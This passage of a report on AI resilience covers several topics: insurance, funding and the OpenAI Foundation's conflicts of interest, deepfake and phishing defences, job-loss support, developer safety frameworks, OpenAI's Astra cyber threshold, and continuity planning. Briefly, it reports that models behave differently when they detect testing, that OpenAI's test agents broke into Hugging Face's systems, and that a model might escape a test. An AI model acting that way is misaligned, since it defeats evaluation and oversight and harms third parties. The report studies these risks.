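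Specialist cover was also available from the reinsurer Munich Re, which had offered insurance against poor AI performance since 2018, and from Armilla, which began selling cover for AI failures in 2025 with backing from underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Such policies can suit a firm whose chatbot gives a customer the wrong price, but little can be inferred from them about whether anyone could insure a failure that affects a whole country.

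Insuring against AI failures is difficult because many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, usually between 80 and 120, at an average yearly cost of $100 million. If one fault would hit all the firms together, the average is the same, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer would owe $10 billion. It could limit its payments or buy reinsurance, but beyond some point only a government could pay, and it would then want a say in the precautions.

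### Resilience as a competitive advantage

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience can help firms and nations outperform their rivals. If he is right, they have a selfish reason to invest in resilience, which they may overlook if they count only the losses it would avoid.

Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with many interacting parts and little slack, because people can't foresee every way small failures will combine. Companies are now adding fast-acting AI agents to such systems. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only a fifth of companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

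If AI accidents become common, the benefit left after subtracting the losses they cause matters more than the total benefit. Building on earlier work by Ding, Jackson describes the development of advanced AI as a sprint and its use over the following years as a marathon. A country that is slower to develop advanced AI could still gain more from using it if it has fewer or milder accidents.

For example, suppose country A gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI but loses $40 billion of it to accidents. Country B starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only $20 billion. *t* years after A starts, A has netted $60*t* billion and B has netted $80(*t* − 2) billion, so B catches up after eight years. If A's accidents cost only $25 billion a year, B catches up after 32 years. Jackson's argument is strongest if accidents are expensive. The first country could also use its early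 lead to keep rivals from catching up.

His scenarios are hypothetical and leave out how benefits and losses are divided within a country. A country could benefit overall while the owners of AI companies received most of the gains and hospital patients suffered many of the accidents.

The argument also works better for nations than for firms. The electricity company in the earlier example keeps only $0.6 million of the $3.6 million its measure saves, and competition alone won't make it count the other $3 million. If everyone else who benefits lives in the same country, the national government has a reason to count the full $3.6 million. Jackson recommends action by individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and local governments as well as national ones, which fits this reasoning, but many of those actions would still need public money or rules.

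### Who pays now

The largest pledge is the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion, which covers curing diseases as well as AI resilience. The Foundation hasn't said how it will divide the money. In March 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including on jobs and community programmes.

Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that by June the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, about 0.5% of the $25 billion. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Research on model safety may be valuable, but much of it is an upstream measure, so not all the $130 million would help society withstand a failure. In early November, none of the Foundation's ten latest announcements named the recipients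 of these grants.

*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million from the OpenAI Foundation for scientific datasets, partly because no single institution may have enough incentive to pay for them. The same problem affects many resilience measures. The Foundation also gave $50 million to 163 American community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Those grants support local services, arts and journalism, which may help communities adapt to AI, but they don't fund emergency preparedness.

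The Foundation's actual spending started slowly and then increased. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), published in December by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. These figures cover all its programmes.

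Some public and independent grants for this work are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute set up an £8.5 million programme in 2024 for research on "systemic AI safety", which includes making society and infrastructure safer as AI spreads. It offered up to £200,000 per project. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* reports that the foundation has given $3.4 million to study whether AI's scores on biology tests reflect what it can help people do in a laboratory.

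| Funder | Amount | Purpose | What the funder provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | AI resilience | Grants, still being finalised in June 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Cyber defence of essential services | Tools, training and technical help |
| UK government | £100 million | A biosecurity laboratory | Public funding |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million | The same laboratory | Credits and access to models |
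| UK AI Security Institute | £8.5 million | Systemic AI safety | Research grants |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $5 million | 11 AI safety projects | Research grants |
| Hewlett Foundation | $3.4 million | Testing AI's biological abilities | A research grant |

The Straits Times reports OpenAI's cyber commitment in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), and Stan (2026) gives the figures for the laboratory in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists the AI Safety Fund's grants in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

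Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put worldwide corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million for resilience equals about 0.05% of that. The comparison leaves out what hospitals and other firms spend on their own backups and security, which nobody counts as AI resilience, so it is a better measure of dedicated funding than of society's total effort.

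### When developers pay for resilience

There is a good case for making developers pay, because they profit from technology that creates costs for others and have money that small public bodies lack. Zaremba says the Foundation expects to focus on organisations with fewer resources to defend themselves, which are also the least likely to pay for the necessary work on their own.

But most of the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success. Its OpenAI shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's account of the tax filing. A 10% fall in their value would cost the Foundation nearly $17 billion, about 400 times what it gave away that year. If a grantee found that slower releases or stricter liability would make society safer, the Foundation could lose far more than it spent on the grant.

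Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of OpenAI. One of the other two is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, is a co-founder of OpenAI. These links don't prove that the Foundation has influenced any grantee's findings, but researchers who hope for another grant may avoid some questions without anyone telling them to.

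The choice of projects can matter more than pressure on individual researchers. A programme could fund work on vaccines and cyber defence while leaving out research on whether developers should release fewer dangerous capabilities. Even if every grant were useful, the programme would favour downstream measures that let the company continue as before. The Foundation does fund model safety as well as downstream measures, but it also controls OpenAI and could require safer conduct directly.

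Help given as products creates another conflict. Credits may let a biosecurity laboratory use models it couldn't otherwise afford, but they also encourage it to build its work around those models. When the credits run out, the laboratory may have to pay for the models or start again with others. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants avoid this problem because recipients can choose any tool or none. A laboratory could ask for cash, or for credits that work with several companies' models.

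Zaremba cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, as an example of what made electricity safe. American fire insurers supported its early work in the 1890s. They had to pay when products caused fires, so they had a direct financial reason to want strict tests. The OpenAI Foundation has a reason to prevent disasters that would damage OpenAI, but it also benefits when customers believe the company's products are safe, whether or not they are.

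An independent board could choose grantees and fund them for several years at a time, under contracts that let them publish without the donor's approval. Governments could go further and replace some voluntary donations with a levy. Charging 0.1% on the $252 billion invested in AI in 2024 would have raised about $250 million, more than 20 times the budget of the UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety programme. Companies might pass the cost on to customers or move some investment elsewhere, but they could no longer withdraw the money if they disliked the research.

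## Preparing individuals and communities

Scam calls, false stories and redundancy notices reach people individually. People can take some precautions themselves, such as checking a story before they believe it, but they need others to provide the rest, such as a benefit that covers the rent after they lose a job. Researchers have tested many of these measures on ordinary people, which is unusual in AI resilience, and the most popular ones have often done badly.

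### Spotting a fake

A deepfake is AI-generated media made to look or sound real. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall detection accuracy of 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Medium | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
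| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |

Every interval includes 50%, so the results are compatible with guessing. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of faces and concluded that people beat chance, with 56.1% accuracy. Both figures are in the mid-fifties, so the disagreement hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust a photo.

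Newer fakes aren't always harder to spot. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed 524 people real photos and faces from five image generators. Before any training, participants judging one image at a time were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, from 2020, but 75% to 82% of the time with GPT-5, whose faces often looked too perfect. Developers could correct that flaw, so relying on it would be unwise.

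Cloned voices are the bigger worry for impersonation. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices with a cheap commercial service. Participants who heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker thought both were the same person about 80% of the time. A separate group, told that some voices were artificial, correctly identified 61% of the clones as artificial and 67% of the real voices as real.

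Other clones are less convincing. In *VIPBench* (2026), a test of how people perceive voice identity, participants judged a clone and its original to be different people in 41% of responses. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scam scripts instead of neutral sentences, and participants were right only 37.5% of the time. The study had only 22 participants and four voices, so it doesn't show that people generally do worse than chance, but participants gave many of their wrong answers with moderate or high confidence.

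Even the better accuracy that Barrington and colleagues measured would be of little use on the phone. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 calls that seem to come from relatives use cloned voices. Someone with that accuracy would catch about 6 of the clones but would also suspect 323 of the 990 genuine calls, so fewer than 2% of their suspicions would be right (6 ÷ 329). It makes more sense to verify the identity of every caller who asks for money or a password, however they sound.

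### Training people to spot fakes

Training helps people detect fakes a little better. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65% in experiments that tried to improve detection, though some of those experiments gave people AI support or exaggerated the flaws in the fakes. Stockner and colleagues found an equivalent figure of 62% for faces.

In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge 40 videos, told them the right answer after each one, and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one set of videos and from 60% to 68% on another. The participants had already seen the answers, so the gains are weak evidence of how they would do with a new fake. They also overrated their own accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

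It may be harder to teach people to recognise AI voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played human and AI voices, labelled as such, to 30 people for 12 minutes. The listeners' brain responses to the two kinds of voice became more distinct, but they barely improved at telling them apart.

Guo and colleagues got the most encouraging results by teaching people which flaws to look for, using a short video and practice questions. Lessons about GPT-5's flaws raised accuracy on single GPT-5 images from 82% to 94%, and across the experiment accuracy had not declined significantly after five months among the 342 people who returned. But general lessons covering all five generators left accuracy on GPT-5 images almost unchanged, at about 76%, and made people reject more real photos in three of the five tests. The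 general lessons are closer to what a public campaign could offer, because scam victims don't know which generator the criminal used.

### Phishing training

Employers have been training staff to recognise fraudulent emails for about twenty years, usually by sending them a fake phishing email and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a large randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital group.

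The hospital group sent ten different fake emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four of the groups, people who clicked saw a lesson. The lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about the email that had fooled them. In the fifth group, the control, people who clicked saw an error page.

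The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made far more difference. Among untrained staff, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently people had taken the compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked.

One likely reason is that people ignored the lessons. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and people finished only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

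A gain of 1.7 points is worth even less against an attacker who needs only one person to click. Suppose a criminal emails 50 people who each have a 10% chance of clicking. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one click is:

**1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%**

Reducing each person's risk to 8.3% lowers this to 98.7%.

Training can also backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees of another company for 15 months and found that those offered voluntary lessons after clicking became more likely to fall for later emails. This may be because the lessons made them feel protected by the IT department. A later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found smaller benefits and no harm overall, but describes the training as a possible source of overconfidence. According to Ho and colleagues, the trained employees in that study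 did no better than those who only received a warning about the consequences of failing again.

Some results are much better. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% fall in susceptibility to phishing within six to eight months of continuous training. But click rates can range from under 2% to over 30% depending only on the email, so the fall could be partly due to later emails being easier to recognize. The best way to rule that out is to compare trained staff with untrained staff who receive the same emails.

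### Protection that needs less vigilance

Ho and colleagues suggest spending on technical protection instead. A password manager fills in a password only on the website it belongs to, so it won't fill it in on a convincing copy. Security keys and passkeys protect better, because the login works only with the genuine site and the user has no password to give away. In 2019 Google reported that codes sent by text message stopped 76% of targeted attacks on accounts, while none of the users who relied only on security keys fell victim. Google sells such keys, but the way they work explains the result.

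Secure login doesn't help when the victim sends the money willingly. People also need a rule they can follow under pressure, such as hanging up and ringing back on a number they already have. This works however convincing the voice clone is, but a frightened person may forget the rule or believe a caller who says their phone is broken. A family can prepare by agreeing on a second person to ring.

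British banks that suspect fraud may now hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual, which gives the victim time to talk to somebody. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that the refund rule for fraud victims, introduced in October 2024, has cut losses from the bank transfers it covers by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The firms with the most fraud beforehand improved most, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*.

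The evaluation found no significant sign that refunds make people careless, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) notes in *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment fraud*. In a survey of 1,500 adults, covered by FF News in *International Fraud Awareness Week*, refunded victims also reported feeling more vigilant, although they may still fall for another scam. Between October 2024 and March 2026, payment firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, according to Payment Systems Regulator (2026) data.

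About 31% of the 438,300 claims reported in that period fell outside the scheme. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) warns that some fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, so the true reduction could be smaller.

| Measure | What the person has to do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Spot every fake | A better fake, or a busy day |
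| Security key or passkey | Set it up and keep it safe | The victim sends money willingly |
| Ringing back | Follow the rule every time | The caller talks them out of it |
| Payment delay | Wait | The victim still believes the scammer afterwards |
| Refund | Make a claim | The payment is outside the scheme |

### Manipulation and false information

Teaching plays a larger part in protecting people from false information than from fraud, because banks can sometimes refund stolen money. Media literacy teaching gives people ways to judge sources and claims. In a 2020 study by Guess, Lerner and colleagues, Americans who read a short list of tips for spotting false news became 26.5% better at telling false headlines from mainstream ones. The share who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32% to 24%. The improvement was still measurable several weeks later. Highly educated Indians improved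 by 17.5%, but the effect had disappeared by the follow-up, and the tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India.

Longer courses seem to work better. Badrinathan (2021) reported that an hour of face-to-face teaching in the Indian state of Bihar had no significant effect overall. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested a four-month school course there with 13,500 students in 583 villages. The students became better at telling true health information from false, and the benefit remained four months later. It also extended to political stories the course hadn't covered, and to the students' parents.

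American schools have had some success with "lateral reading", which means leaving a website to find out what others say about it. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) found that students who had six lessons on it improved more than similar students who didn't have the lessons. This skill should stay useful for longer than a list of visual flaws to look for in fakes, because it doesn't depend on how a fake looks.

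Prebunking warns people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices, and ran two of them as YouTube adverts. Within a day, viewers were about 5% better at recognising the technique in a test question. The effect is small, but adverts can reach millions of people cheaply. People who recognise a technique in a quiz may still fall for it when they agree with the message.

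The effects of prebunking fade. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) found that the benefit of a prebunking game lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly, but had mostly disappeared after two months when they didn't. The tests seem to have worked as reminders, so a campaign before an election would need repeating.

Measures against misinformation may also make people doubt true information. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but they also reduced belief in true ones. The evidence on prebunking is mixed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with prebunking games and concluded that the games had mostly made players more suspicious of all news. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues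 (2025) pooled a larger set of experiments and found that prebunking improved people's ability to tell true news from false without making them generally suspicious.

This side effect matters because most of what people read is true. Suppose someone sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and a lesson reduces belief in the false stories by 8 percentage points and in the true ones by 2. The person then believes 0.4 fewer false stories (5 × 0.08) and 1.9 fewer true ones (95 × 0.02). The lesson could still be worthwhile if the false stories are dangerous, but a trial that measures only belief in false stories would miss the drop in belief in true ones.

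AI literacy programmes teach what AI can do and where it fails. The best known is probably *Elements of AI*, a free online course launched in 2018 by the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor. More than a million people have signed up. Enrolment suggests that people want to learn, but it doesn't measure whether they later question a chatbot's advice or refuse a scam. A trial could compare how often graduates and people on a waiting list accept a confident wrong answer.

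### Losing a job

When AI replaces someone's work, income support limits the immediate hardship and retraining helps them recover. The economist Jonathan Gruber estimated in 1997 that Americans who lost their jobs cut their spending on food by 6.8% on average, but would have cut it by 22% without unemployment insurance. But Ganong and Noel (2019) found that household spending dropped by about 12% when benefits ran out.

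Unemployment insurance also tends to require a record of past work. If employers stop hiring beginners because AI does the junior tasks, many of the people affected will never have had a job. They would need a grant, a paid apprenticeship or some other support that doesn't depend on past contributions.

The results of retraining depend heavily on the programme. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes and found that average effects were close to zero at first but larger after two or three years, especially for programmes that taught skills. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) studied American programmes that trained low-paid workers for good jobs in particular industries, and found that earnings rose by 12% to 34%. Those programmes screened applicants and gave them practical support, so a general online course is unlikely to do as well.

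The closest precedent for helping workers displaced by AI may be Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Hyman (2018) compared similar workers whose applications went to stricter or more lenient officials. Those who got help, which included retraining and longer unemployment benefits, earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those who did not, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

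Most of these programmes helped a limited number of people enter a job market that still had room for them. If AI hit many occupations at once, the same programmes would probably help less. Davis and von Wachter (2011) found that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs eventually lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6%, but 2.8 years' if it was above 8%.

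Workers would also compete for the same new jobs. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomised a French job-search programme across local areas as well as between individuals. Participants found stable work faster, but partly at the expense of other jobseekers, particularly where jobs were scarce. Comparing only participants with non-participants can make this displacement look like success. Card and colleagues found that programmes are more likely to look effective in a recession, which displacement could partly explain.

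Workers who retrain might lose their new jobs to AI too. Suppose retraining costs $10,000 and raises yearly pay by $4,000, so it takes two and a half years to pay for itself. If AI takes over the new job after two years, the worker is $2,000 worse off and has to start again. When nobody can tell which jobs will last, longer income support may be safer than retraining everyone. Governments can make benefits last longer automatically when unemployment rises, so people don't have to wait for a new law.

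### People who are harder to protect

Age is the most familiar risk factor. In Singapore, elderly victims had the highest average losses of any age group in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Lain and colleagues found that the youngest and oldest employees were both more likely to fall for phishing. Circumstances matter too. The most vulnerable employees in that study used computers every day for repetitive work in one specialised program. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* reports that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during onboarding but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing.

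Some people remain at risk from phishing despite repeated lessons. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 phishing tests on 19,341 university employees and concluded that repeat clicking mostly reflects lasting differences between people. Someone who keeps clicking would probably benefit more from a security key than from another lesson.

In extreme cases, the authorities can take away a person's control of their own money to protect them from scams. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of someone they reasonably believe is about to pay a scammer (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, 2025). The police had issued only 12 orders by mid-February 2026 (Shanmugam, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, 2026). Singapore's scam losses fell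 by 17.9% in the first half of 2026 (Goh, *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, 2026), but so few orders can't explain much of that fall.

Local groups can help earlier and less forcefully. A library could help people set up passkeys, and a community centre could let them practise hanging up on a scam caller. Both can also give people someone to ask, which helps because scammers often tell victims to keep the matter secret. After a layoff, they can help people claim benefits and compare courses. Schools can reach parents as well as children, as the Bihar course did.

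There is some evidence that media literacy teaching helps older people. Moore and Hancock (2022) found that older Americans who took an online course improved from judging 64% of headlines correctly to 85%, while a comparison group hardly changed. But those who took the course had chosen to, and the people most at risk may never sign up. There is much less trial evidence for teaching by libraries and local groups than for teaching in schools, so a council that funds these groups should measure the results.

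### How much to ask of individuals

Many specialists think society asks too much of individuals. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), a survey of 386 technology experts, found strong support for putting institutions first instead of relying on personal "grit". The survey measures opinion, but it supports the objection that resilience shifts the burden onto individuals, as do the fraud trials. If an annual course makes no measurable difference, its main effect is to let an employer blame the employees who took it.

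The case for relying on government is weaker for false information. A government that decided what people may believe would itself be dangerous, so people have to rely more on their own judgement. Workers who lose their jobs can choose a training course and apply for new jobs, but they can't create vacancies or pay their own benefits.

Informed users also notice things that automatic systems miss. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and the reports revealed hundreds of real phishing campaigns that were new to the company. The speed of reports during the tests suggested that the company could detect a new campaign within minutes. Hydari and colleagues found that people who had just clicked on a phishing email tended to click again, but that lessons urging people to report suspicious emails could largely remove this tendency.

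Reporting needs far fewer vigilant people than prevention does. In Hydari and colleagues' data, employees reported only 5.6% of the fake emails. If 100 people receive the same message and each has an independent 5.6% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.944¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.7%. The security team can then remove the message from everyone else's inbox, if someone reads the report in time. When a scammer uses a cloned voice to call one person at home, nobody else has a chance to report the call first.

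## Preparing organisations

Organisations can prepare in ways that individuals can't. A hospital can buy spare equipment, hire security specialists and rehearse an emergency with the people who would handle it. How an organisation is involved with AI determines what it should prepare for. Developers have to control what they build. Deployers have to keep working when an AI service fails, and operators of power, water and transport have to do the same while cities rely on them.

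### Managing risk as a cycle

The *International AI Safety Report* describes risk management as a cycle in which an organisation identifies its risks, analyses and evaluates them, and mitigates the ones it won't accept. Governance is at the centre of the cycle because somebody has to set the limits, take responsibility for each risk and be told when something goes wrong.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to draft the discharge letters that tell a patient's family doctor which medicines to continue. Managers ask doctors, pharmacists and patients what could go wrong, and learn that the agent might leave out a drug, invent one or stop working on a busy day.

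In risk analysis, the hospital estimates how large each risk is, and in evaluation it compares that estimate with what it will accept. Pharmacists check 1,000 drafts and find 12 dangerous errors, but the hospital's limit is 2. As a mitigation, the hospital requires a doctor to read every letter. If doctors catch 90% of the errors, 1.2 per 1,000 remain and the agent passes. If they catch only 70%, perhaps because hundreds of good drafts have made them less careful, 3.6 remain and it fails. The hospital therefore has to measure how many errors the doctors catch as well as how many the agent makes.

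Governance makes sure that somebody acts on these numbers. The hospital can keep a risk register, a list that gives each risk an owner and a planned response, and it can protect staff who report problems. It then has to repeat the cycle, because the supplier may update the model or staff may start using it for a new purpose.

The analysis is often the weakest step. The Report warns that test conditions differ from real use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, can miss serious flaws, so a clean result doesn't prove that the risk is low. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision about acceptable risk before it releases a model, although people outside the organisation would bear much of the harm from a bad decision.

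### Developers' safety frameworks

Since 2023, several leading developers have published frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Most cover cyberattacks, advanced autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Many of the actions in these frameworks are if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, then the developer will guard the model's weights more closely and monitor its use in real time. A company that decides on its response in advance should find it harder to make excuses later, when it has a finished product and faces competition.

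| Framework | Main risks covered | Thresholds | What happens when a model reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | High and Critical | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research; cyberattacks under assessment | AI Safety Levels | Stricter standards for security and deployment |
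| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alert thresholds | Security and deployment measures suited to the level |

All three versions date from 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Such changes may be improvements, but they also show that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it no longer wants to keep it.

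The *International AI Safety Report* considers companies' risk management frameworks the most detailed voluntary ones in use, but finds their effectiveness uncertain. Unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, they rarely set numerical risk limits. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept some better than others. Some governments now require large developers to publish a framework, which makes it easier to notice when they don't follow it.

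The frameworks consist mostly of upstream measures, but they can also help people downstream. When a company announces that a model has reached a threshold, a hospital learns what attackers may soon be able to do.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026 while testing a new model called Astra. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hard targets when given only a general goal.

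At this level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, even for a model the company does not plan to release. A model can do damage before its release, for instance if someone steals it or it escapes from a test. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards for deployment, which top management can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

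On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused some internal work on the model, isolated its test environments and restricted Astra's access to networks and tools. It also strengthened the protection of the model's weights and began monitoring every run in which the model acted as an agent. Containment was already a concern because OpenAI's test agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

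By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had confirmed that the model was the company's first to meet the threshold. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would be able to use its full cyber capabilities. Two days later the company released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. In November the company introduced a specialised model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* described plans to give more trusted defenders access.

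The framework seems to have affected what OpenAI did. The company slowed down on suspicion, without waiting for proof, and told the public. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the broad release. OpenAI set the threshold and decided when its safeguards were good enough, although it said government agencies and safety groups would help test the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's test with the safeguards off showed that the dangerous ability remains in the model, so public safety depends heavily on those safeguards. For a hospital, the most useful part of the episode was the announcement on 7 August, which gave security teams almost four weeks' notice of the release and probably several months' notice of an open-weight model with similar abilities.

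### Working without the AI

A deployer can't repair a developer's model, so it needs a way to manage without it. Organisations made continuity plans for fires, floods and computer failures long before they used AI, and the international standard ISO 22301 sets out the general method. For AI, the plan has six steps:

1. List the functions that depend on AI.
2. Decide how long each one can stop.
3. Prepare a fallback and test it.
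4. Keep staff able to do the work themselves.
5. Avoid depending on a single supplier.
6. Rehearse a failure.

The list in the first step should include AI built into other products, as well as chatbots that staff use without telling anyone. A hospital might find that its transcription tool, appointment system and IT help desk all send requests to the same model.

The tolerable outage depends on how fast unfinished work builds up. For work that can wait in a queue:

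**tolerable outage = largest safe backlog ÷ (daily arrivals − daily manual capacity)**

Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort 200 referrals a day by urgency. Staff can sort 120 a day by hand, and doctors consider a backlog of up to 240 safe. If the AI fails, the backlog grows by 80 a day, so the hospital can manage for three days. When the AI comes back, it can sort 250 referrals a day, which reduces the backlog by only 50 a day. Patients would feel the effects of a three-day outage for almost five days after it ended.

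Some work can't wait at all, so each function needs its own limit and fallback. These are illustrative:

| Function | Tolerable outage | Fallback | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that a patient is getting worse | Minutes | Nurses check patients more often | Whether there are enough nurses at night |
| Transcribing consultations | One day | Doctors type their own notes | How many appointments they have to cancel |
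| Sorting referrals | Three days | Trained staff sort them by hand | How fast the backlog grows |
| Answering questions about bills | One week | A recorded message | Whether urgent calls still get through |

The manual capacity in the formula will fall if staff lose practice. If they can sort only 80 referrals a day instead of 120, the tolerable outage drops from three days to two. If the hospital has dismissed everyone who knew how to sort them by hand, it drops to just over one day.

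Some evidence suggests that people lose such skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced the system to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall, and the system wasn't general-purpose AI. Still, a hospital could guard against the problem with little disruption by having staff sort referrals by hand one day a month. In the example, this would create a backlog of 80 referrals, which the AI could clear in less than two days.

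A plan should also cover AI that keeps running but gives wrong answers, which is harder to notice than an outage. A faulty update, for example, might put urgent referrals at the bottom of the list for weeks. Staff need to check a sample of the output regularly, and somebody on every shift needs the authority to switch the AI off.

### When everyone has the same supplier

The CrowdStrike update that disrupted Australian banks and airlines in July 2024 shows how much damage one supplier can do by mistake. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines worldwide. Technicians had to repair many of them in person, because a computer that couldn't start couldn't download a fix.

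Fallbacks made a big difference. Many family doctors' surgeries in England lost their booking and records system but kept working on paper. Delta Air Lines struggled to locate its crews and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its rivals recovered sooner.

Testing the update on a few machines first would have caught the fault. But CrowdStrike sent this type of update to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to delay new versions of the software. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over updates. Deployers should ask AI suppliers for the same, though delaying an update that closes a security hole leaves systems exposed for longer. A few hours' trial on a small group of machines is a reasonable compromise for most updates.

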